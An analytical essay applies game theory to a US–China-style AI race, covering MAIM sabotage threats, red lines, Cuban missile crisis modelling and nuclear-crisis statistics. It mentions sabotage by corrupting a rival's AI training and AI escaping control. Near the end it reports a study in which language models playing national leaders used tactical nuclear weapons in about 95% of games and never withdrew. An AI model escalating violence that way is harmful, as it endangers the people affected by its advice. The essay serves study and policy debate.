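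Governments could escalate their attacks in stages, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting an AI system during training. They could then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down at each stage. The threat of attack alone might be enough to make countries police themselves, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats this as one of several possible futures for AI.

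Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two motives for sabotage. A rival with a superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, or destroy them if it lost control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that even a racing state's allies would have reason for alarm, since a loss of control would threaten them. It stresses that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

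### What each state would pay to stop a race

These writers don't compare states with different fears, so the calculations in this section again extend their work. Suppose one state is racing alone, with a solo risk of 10%. The state that stays out has an expected payoff of −1 if it is State H and −0.2 if it is State L. If sabotage would restore a mutual pause, worth 0.5 to each, State H would accept a loss of up to 1.5 to carry it out, and State L up to 0.7.

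In both figures, 0.5 is the value of regaining an equal share of the prize, which corresponds to the fear of domination. The rest, 1 for State H and 0.2 for State L, is the value of removing the risk of catastrophe. If domination were the only worry, both states would value sabotage equally, so State H's advantage comes entirely from the fear of losing control.

State L may also do better by joining the race than by giving up a lot to stop it. If a second racer would raise the risk only from 10% to 15%, State L could get 0.125 by joining, so it would give up at most 0.375 to stop the race. State H would still rather stay out than join, and would still give up up to 1.5.

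Sabotage helps State H even in games where yielding would not make it safer, because stopping its rival would. If a second racer adds no danger, both states race, with expected payoffs of −0.55 for State H and 0.25 for State L. Returning to a mutual pause would raise State H's payoff by 1.05 and State L's by 0.25.

State H gained by seeming unafraid in Schelling's contest, but its threat of sabotage is believable only if State L knows how frightened it is. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that MAIM requires each government to believe that the other sees advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that has spent years playing down the danger would find it hard to convince anyone that it would risk a war over that danger.

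Real governments may not yet fear superintelligence enough to sabotage a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, which would make them less likely to attack.

### War as a second shared danger

Sabotage might be too dangerous to threaten. This is the main objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

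Suppose that a war is worth −10 to both states, and that sabotage always stops the race unless it starts a war. State H would then accept up to a 14.3% risk of war to stop State L. State L gets 0.7 by racing alone and 0.5 from a mutual pause, a difference of only 0.2, so it would accept at most a 1.9% risk of war to keep racing. The next table shows how these limits change with the solo risk, assuming that State H would rather stay out of the race than join it.

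| Solo risk | State H gains by stopping the race | State L gains by racing on | War risk State H accepts | War risk State L accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.35 | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 14.3% | 1.9% |
| 15% | 2.0 | 0.05 | 19.0% | 0.5% |

When the shared danger is an AI catastrophe, State L's critical risk is 33% and State H's is 9%. State H becomes the more resolute of the two when the shared danger is war, even though both fear war equally. This is because State H would lose a great deal if the race went on, while State L would gain little.

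A cautious government may also fear war more. But at a 10% solo risk, State H's resolve would fall to State L's level only if State H valued a war at about −80, eight times as bad as State L rates it.

State H's advantage depends more on what it would do after State L backed down. If State H would then race alone, State L's expected payoff would be −0.2 instead of 0.5, and State L would accept a war risk of up to 8.4% to avoid that. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney (2025) argues that China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. State H could credibly promise to accept such limits, because at a 10% solo risk only State L would want to break a pause.

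Pride could make State L fight harder than these payoffs imply. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American president who negotiated under threat might look weak, as if giving in to blackmail. But State L would be as resolute as State H only if it valued backing down at about −0.8, which is worse than losing the whole race safely.

### Threatening to retaliate

State L could try to make sabotage more dangerous for State H. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, while hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

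Such a threat has the same weakness as the threats in chicken. Once State H has stopped the race, State L would have to give up a mutual pause worth 0.5 to go to war. Suppose State L still finds a way to bind itself, so that any sabotage brings a 20% chance of war. State H would then expect −1.6 from sabotage and −1 from letting the race continue, so it should hold back. But if State H attacks anyway, State L also expects −1.6. State L therefore does better with the commitment than with a mutual pause only if the chance of an attack is below about 9%. That leaves little room for error when State H is terrified of what State L is building.

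The two dangers can also grow together, as in a standoff where State L keeps racing while State H prepares to strike. Suppose for simplicity that both states value victory at 1. If the race adds a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each week, the expected harm is 0.1 a week for State H and 0.02 for State L. Suppose also that a war is worth −10 to State H and −20 to State L, perhaps because State L has more to lose. If the standoff also adds more than a 0.8% chance of war each week, State L suffers the greater expected weekly harm, which makes it the weaker side in a war of attrition.

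Each state therefore wants the contest to be about the danger it fears less. State L would do better to speed up its research than to mobilise its forces, while State H would do better to mobilise. If both do so, the total danger could rise much faster than either intended.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws a similar distinction between starting a war and risking one. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

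### If sabotage only causes delay

Even if the more fearful state has a strong motive to attack, its threat may not stop State L from racing. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that halting a programme leaves a country about as badly off as having a rival destroy it. If so, a country has little to lose by continuing to race.

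In the running example, suppose State L races and State H's sabotage has an even chance of success. If the sabotage succeeds, State L returns to a mutual pause worth 0.5, minus whatever it spent. If the sabotage fails, State L gets 0.7. State L will therefore race unless a successful attack would also destroy something it values at more than 0.2. An added risk of war is a more effective deterrent, since about 2% is enough to stop State L from racing even if the sabotage does no damage.

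Most of the deterrence may therefore come from the danger of escalation. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, teams playing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. If sabotage can't stop a rival from building superintelligence, he argues, a state would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to get out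 of control.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival completely. If State H ties its threats to the most dangerous kinds of research, State L has a reason to choose safer ones. Defending against attack would also divert State L's money and effort from the race. They consider today's AI projects very vulnerable, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground and chip supply chains are fragile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, disagrees about physical attacks, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

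State H would use a much less reliable weapon than State L would. If sabotage carries a 5% risk of war, State H would use it if it had more than a 32% chance of working, while State L would need more than 74%. For a small cyberattack with a 1% risk of war, the thresholds are 6% and 14%. State H might therefore launch attacks that probably won't work, and State L might keep racing because it expects them to fail.

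State L may become harder to sabotage over time. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without giant data centres. If AI also made computer networks much harder to break into, missiles might be State H's only remaining threat, and it would have to choose between doing nothing and taking a very dangerous step.

### Red lines and false alarms

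State H also has to decide when to act. In the nuclear case, a missile launch is an unmistakable signal, but AI progress has no obvious equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human involvement. Abecassis thinks this red line would leave too little time to respond, because others find it plausible that the recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice and act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the recursion taking months to years, and that a deterrent can work without a precise red line.

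State L might still advance in small steps. If each step adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, stopping one step is worth 0.1 to State H. That would justify only about a 1% risk of war, whereas stopping the whole race justified a 14.3% risk. State H's threat therefore works only if State H treats an early step as the start of the race and State L knows it will.

Fear also makes State H more likely to sabotage State L by mistake. Suppose State H isn't sure whether State L is racing in secret, and sabotage carries a 5% risk of war. State H would sabotage State L if it put the chance of secret racing above 35%. State L, in the same position, would wait until it was 75% sure. So State H might sabotage a rival that it thinks is probably keeping its promise.

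AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, explains how such mistakes could arise. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was rushing to build superintelligence. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, which needs no visible construction. Arnold fears that each side might attack early because it expects the other to do so. State L has particular reason to worry about an early attack, because its more fearful rival would act on so little evidence.

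If State L is keeping the pause, it should therefore want State H to see inside its projects, because being attacked would reduce its payoff from 0.5 to about zero at a 5% risk of war. This supports the inspections that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend. They suggest threatening sabotage to obtain them, but Abecassis finds this circular, since a state can't make a convincing threat about something it can't yet observe. Hendrycks and Khoja think that spying could support a rough form of deterrence at first, and that inspections could follow once both governments wanted something safer. They argue that any race to superintelligence creates the dangers of poor information, whether or not governments adopt MAIM.

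Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch and to attack. But an earlier limit would delay some of the benefits of AI, so State L would gain more by breaking it.

### Resilience as an alternative

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development as its proponents predict. The figures are one person's judgment, and the running example suggests that the two 60% estimates depend heavily on how much each government fears a loss of control.

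More recent proposals from RAND researchers move away from sabotage. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would pair the promise with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and stronger protection for society and AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there would be no single moment when one country could seize control.

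These proposals would help State L more than State H. If hardened data centres cut the chance of successful sabotage below 32%, State H would no longer attack when doing so carried a 5% risk of war, and State L could race without being sabotaged. That would reduce the danger of war, but State H would still bear the 10% risk of an AI catastrophe. Mazarr's version also includes work on keeping AI under control. If that work cut the solo risk from 10% to 1%, State H's expected loss from a racing rival would fall from 1 to 0.1, and it would have much less reason to sabotage State L.

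## Evidence from nuclear crises, experiments and simulations

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, or two governments bargaining over the risk of one. Nuclear crises are the closest parallel, because both sides faced a disaster that neither would have chosen but either might have set off. But these crises are rare, and scholars disagree about who won them. Experiments and simulations are easier to control, but their participants don't risk a real national disaster.

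### The Cuban missile crisis day by day

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. In return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

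Dixit and colleagues treat the crisis as a game of chicken played once a day for thirteen days. Each day, each side either concedes or holds out. If both hold out, war breaks out that day with a fixed probability, and if it doesn't, they play again the next day. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and war −C, and both get 0 if they concede on the same day. Each side knows its own C, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

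The daily risks are informed guesses. They start at 1% and reach 20% on October 24, when the blockade took effect and Kennedy put the chance of war at the same figure. On the last day, war is certain if neither side concedes, because the American invasion plans would have gone ahead.

A side concedes on day *n* if its C is above a threshold, Cₙ, which falls as the danger grows. A side exactly at the threshold must do equally well by conceding today or tomorrow. With these payoffs, the condition simplifies to

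Cₙ₋₁ = *p*ₙCₙ² + (1 − *p*ₙ)Cₙ₊₁,

where *p*ₙ is the risk on day *n*. On the last day *p* is 1, so the threshold for the day before is the square of the final one. Dixit and colleagues adjust the final threshold until the sequence, worked backwards, begins at 10.

Dixit and colleagues value losing at −1 instead of 0 as in the running example, so a C on their scale equals a perceived cost of (C − 1)/2 there. The table gives some of their thresholds on both scales.

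| Date | Risk of war if neither concedes | Threshold (C) | As a perceived cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 16 | 1% | 9.85 | 4.4 |
| October 18 | 4% | 7.97 | 3.5 |
| October 20 | 6% | 5.92 | 2.5 |
| October 22 | 10% | 4.33 | 1.7 |
| October 24 | 20% | 2.89 | 0.9 |
| October 26 | 50% | 1.80 | 0.4 |
| October 27 | 75% | 1.42 | 0.2 |
| October 28 | 100% | 1.19 | 0.1 |

Dixit and colleagues put the chance of war over the whole crisis at 58%, but adding up the daily chances correctly gives 16%. The 58% figure is also inconsistent with their own thresholds. War after October 21 is possible only if both sides have a C below about 5.05, which has about a 26% chance. Their table gives a 14% chance of war up to that date, so the total can't be more than 40%. The published total appears to count crises that had already ended in a concession as if they were still going on.

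The 16% is the chance of war before anyone knows how determined either side is. The danger is much greater once both have shown that they will hold out. In the model, a crisis that reaches Saturday, October 27 has a 46% chance of ending in war that day.

The assumed risks may still be too high. If they were right, two sides that both held out until the Sunday had only a 4% chance of avoiding war until then. If every daily risk were half as large, the chance would be 28%. The absence of war is some evidence for the lower risks, though the world may have been very lucky.

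### If one side fears war less

Dixit and colleagues give both sides the same range of costs and leave differences between the sides to future work. The next table extends their model, using their thresholds to show what happens when one side's cost is lower and its rival doesn't know this. The payoffs follow the running example, in which a win is worth 1 and a joint concession 0.5. The rival's cost is a random draw from the original range.

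| Perceived cost | Concedes on | Chance of winning | Chance of war | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | October 18 | 9% | 3% | 0.01 |
| 2 (State L) | October 22 | 46% | 16% | 0.17 |
| 1 | October 24 | 57% | 23% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | October 26 | 63% | 29% | 0.49 |
| 0 | Never | 65% | 35% | 0.65 |

A state with a perceived cost of 2 is about five times as likely to win, and to end up in a war, as a state with a cost of 4. State L's payoff of 0.17 is still far below the 0.5 it would get if both sides backed off at the start. A state would prefer this crisis to a joint retreat only if it considered war less than half as bad as winning is good. State H's cost of 10 is above the range the model allows, and it would concede on the first day.

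Lower fear has a much larger effect if both sides know about it. As in several of the earlier models, even a trivial difference then determines which side concedes, if either does. For example, in a version of the game that lasts one day and ends in certain war if neither side concedes, suppose everyone knows that one side's C lies between 0 and 9.9 and the other's between 0 and 10. In the only equilibrium, the first side never concedes, and the second concedes unless its C is below 1.

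### Were the leaders really so unafraid?

In the model, both sides must have been very hard-line to last as long as they did. A side that held out through Friday, October 26 had a perceived cost below 0.4. By Schelling's formula, its leaders would have accepted a 71% chance of nuclear war rather than lose the dispute over Cuba, which is hard to believe of either Kennedy or Khrushchev.

Dixit and colleagues offer a second explanation, which seems more likely: both sides underestimated the risk until the last two days. Daniel Ellsberg, who served in a working group during the crisis, recalled that he and his immediate superiors had put the chance of war between 0.1% and 1%. He was astonished to hear much higher figures from more senior officials, and later decided they had been right. Junior staff hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control. On October 27 a Soviet commander in Cuba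 read his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended and shot down an American plane. The same day, the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know was aboard.

A government that keeps going in a dangerous contest may be underestimating the danger rather than knowingly accepting it. The same ambiguity would arise in an AI race, where even experts disagree about the danger and near misses like those of October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, might not come in time to correct a low estimate.

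The model also assumes that a side ends the game the day it decides to yield, but the Soviet leadership delayed. It decided on October 22 not to let the crisis lead to war, and by October 25 it was willing to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba. But it kept looking for a better offer, and the Americans knew nothing of its decision. The delay exposed both countries to the most dangerous days of the crisis, although it may have helped Khrushchev obtain the concession on Turkey. A State H that had already decided to give up an AI race might likewise keep racing to get better terms.

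It is also unclear which side feared war less. Khrushchev had reason to think Kennedy weak after their meeting in Vienna and the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba, both in 1961. He may have gambled because of his beliefs about Kennedy, as the challengers in Powell's models gamble because of their beliefs about their rivals. Zagare (2014), in *A game-theoretic history of the Cuban missile crisis*, reviews earlier game-theoretic explanations of the crisis and finds all of them incomplete or deficient. He judges that the Schelling-style explanation conflicts with the consensus view of what happened.

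The Cuban missile crisis supports the idea that two governments can come close to a disaster neither wants, but gives much less support to the idea that the bolder government wins. Once Khrushchev gave way, the danger of war over the missiles fell, although the two sides took until November 20 to settle the details. In an AI race, State H could not be sure that yielding would reduce the danger if State L went on to build the dangerous system.

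### Do states that expect to lose less win more crises?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its rival should suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one and should win more crises. This closely resembles the case for State L. His data cover 20 crises between nuclear powers that began between 1950 and 2001, which yield 26 pairs of opponents because some crises involved more than two nuclear states. He found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win.

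Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that the superior side won only 10 of the 20 crises, which they compare to a coin flip. But in their own list, eight of the other ten crises had no winner, and the side with the smaller arsenal won only twice, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and in Angola in 1975. Ten wins and two losses don't look like a coin flip, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time if arsenals made no difference.

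However, the result depends on a few debatable cases. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, suggest dropping the Congo crisis of 1964, in which the United States helped Belgian forces rescue hostages and didn't confront the Soviet Union directly. They would also treat neither India nor Pakistan as clearly superior in 1999 and 2001, because estimates of the two arsenals overlap. Those changes reduce the record to seven wins and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

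Kroenig's main evidence is a regression that estimates the effect of superiority while holding constant factors such as conventional strength and the stakes. It uses two rows of data for each pair of opponents, one from each side. These rows aren't independent, since one state's victory is the other's defeat. Kroenig allowed for this by grouping the rows, but Higgins and colleagues found that a coding error had produced 17 groups instead of 26. When they correct the error, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if superiority had no effect) rises from 0.003 to 0.039. When they also use a method better suited to small samples, it rises to 0.072, which is not significant by the usual 0.05 standard. Neither change alters Kroenig's judgement of who won or who had the larger arsenal.

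Higgins and colleagues find a more consistent link between winning and a secure second-strike force, one that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Such a force ensures that the other side suffers in a nuclear war, but it doesn't necessarily spare its owner much. If such a force wins crises, a state may get its way by making its rival more afraid, without being any less afraid itself. Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing any strong conclusions from so few cases.

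### Threats that ask a rival to give something up

Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that many of the victories Kroenig counts are successes of deterrence, which keeps a rival from acting, rather than compellence, which makes it change course or surrender something. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, for example, the United States counts as the winner because China didn't attack Taiwan.

*Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, examines compellence alone. It uses a different set of cases, 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded something and threatened force. Some threats had several challengers or targets, so there are 242 challenger-target pairs. Nuclear states got their way about 20% of the time, and states without nuclear weapons more than 30%. The chapter reports no advantage from nuclear weapons, even for a state with nuclear superiority over its opponent.

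Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by arguing that a challenger usually has too little to gain for its nuclear threat to be believable. It has already lived without the thing it wants, and using a nuclear weapon to get it would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. Schelling's theory expects leaders to raise the risk on purpose, but Sechser and Fuhrmann find that they seldom do, and that they often pass up the chance even when they are about to lose politically. The theory may therefore be a better guide to what nuclear states could do than to what they usually do.

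The case against Kroenig's data is persuasive. He relied on a general database of international crises, and about 85% of its cases contain no coercive threat. The American ultimatum to Iraq to leave Kuwait failed, leading to the 1991 Gulf War, but researchers using the database often count the war as a victory for the United States because the American-led coalition won the fighting.

Kroenig (2013) criticizes their data in turn. In the published results, he says, neither nuclear weapons, conventional strength nor the stakes has a statistically significant effect on whether a threat succeeds. Some results in the online appendix even suggest that weaker states are better at coercion, which he finds so implausible that he suspects the cases were miscoded. He also argues that their theory leaves out the question modern deterrence theory starts from, which Schelling and Powell set out to answer: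 how states could use threats that nobody would carry out deliberately.

Selection may explain part of the odd result. A weak state has good reason to make only the threats it expects to succeed, so those threats should work fairly often. Kroenig rejects this explanation, citing the appendix, but it is difficult to rule out. Selection is also a problem for any test of the State L and State H models. When both governments know which of them is less afraid, State H concedes before a crisis starts, so the cases in which lower fear worked best might never enter the data.

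Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that when a state's nuclear capabilities didn't enter into the initial decision about the crisis, those capabilities should influence how it ends. A state that could inflict much more damage than its opponent should then have a better chance of success. They put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, somewhat above Sechser and Fuhrmann's figure.

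The individual cases are as disputed as the statistics. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses declassified documents to challenge four cases that advocates of nuclear superiority often cite: Cuba, the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the 1999 Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. Pakistan was close to defeat on the ground at Kargil when it agreed to withdraw, which explains the outcome without reference to India's nuclear arsenal.

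The difference between deterrence and compellence may be more useful for the AI question than either side's percentages. If State L starts racing first and State H stays out, State L only has to deter its rival from joining. If both are already racing, State L has to compel a government to abandon a project on which it has spent heavily, which the nuclear record suggests is much harder.

The record of nuclear crises is a poor test of how fear affects their outcomes, because an arsenal is at best a rough guide to how bad a government thinks a nuclear war would be. A state might have twice as many warheads as its rival and still expect to lose most of its cities. It may also have a stronger economy and more allies, which could help it win crises for reasons unrelated to fear. An AI race also has no obvious counterpart to a larger arsenal, because a lead in computing power doesn't protect a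 country from an AI that has escaped control.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

A leader's reputation is closer to what these models mean by low fear. President Nixon is the best-known believer in the "madman theory", the idea that an adversary will give way to a leader it thinks is capable of anything. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus distinguishes leaders who calculate normally but want extreme things from leaders who don't seem to calculate at all. She also asks whether a leader shows the trait only in a particular dispute or in everything they do.

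McManus argues that the most useful reputation is for extreme preferences about the matter in dispute. A leader who seems mad in general may make believable threats but can't make believable promises, so an adversary has less to gain by giving in. State L fits the useful type fairly well, since it reasons normally and differs from its rival only in how much it fears an AI catastrophe. But its promise to pause is also hard to believe at moderate levels of risk, where earlier calculations showed that it is the state with a reason to cheat.

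McManus's statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), measures leaders' reputations from news coverage. It found that a reputation for madness tended to harm general deterrence, a state's ability to avoid being challenged, but could sometimes help once a crisis had begun. This suggests that a government that seems reckless may face more confrontations but do better in some of them.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Joshua Schwartz, 2023) reports survey experiments in which seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage against foreign adversaries but did significant political damage at home. That damage can undermine the strategy, since an adversary has less reason to yield to a leader whose own public may not support the threat. In an AI race, voters worried about the technology could weaken a leader who treated the danger lightly. A government that doesn't depend on voters might suffer less,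 although powerful officials can also object.

Fear also varies between leaders of the same country. Rose McDermott and her colleagues stress that individuals differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so a change of leader could turn State L into State H without any new evidence about AI. A rival that expected such a change would have a reason to hold out longer.

A leader's reputation for madness affects how a rival thinks the leader might behave, whether the shared danger comes from nuclear weapons or AI. But a threat to launch missiles is meant to influence the rival, whereas a government that races recklessly may simply want the technology. State H could conclude from State L's recklessness that State L will never yield, or that State L's system would be too dangerous to allow. The second conclusion would give State H more reason to race or resort to sabotage.

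### Laboratory races and simulated crises

Few experiments resemble an AI race at all. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, described earlier, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it.

In the experiment, a player who stops taking risks becomes safe whatever the other player does, and neither can threaten the other with a shared disaster. The experiment therefore leaves out the central problem in Chicken and brinkmanship models. Repeating it with language models instead of people does not remove these limits.

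The volunteer's dilemma experiments described earlier look less like an AI race but are more relevant to the question, because the players share the disaster. Their results favour State L. However, the stakes were small and players knew exactly what would happen if nobody volunteered, whereas governments would be guessing at both the probability and the size of the disaster.

An experiment to test these models wouldn't be hard to design. Two players could share a single risk of losing their entire stakes, while the experimenters varied the size of each stake and how much the risk rose when both players raced instead of one. The models predict that the player with the larger stake will give way when a second racer adds a lot of risk, and will keep racing when it adds none.

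Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer to a real crisis but uses no human players. Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks occurred rarely. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew.

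Threats in these games led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had credible reputations. In the brinkmanship models, clear evidence of a rival's resolve should make the less resolute side concede, but Payne's models seem to have escalated in response to it. If governments responded the same way, State L could convince State H that it was unafraid and get a more dangerous race instead of a concession.

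Payne's games with language models are a reason for caution rather than a forecast. A language model playing a president has no country to lose, so the games can't show how a frightened leader would act. Payne also didn't try to make one side fear a shared disaster more than the other. The results depended on the model, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. The games would be much more relevant if governments began to rely on AI for advice in a crisis, because that advice might lead two cautious governments to act as if neither were afraid.
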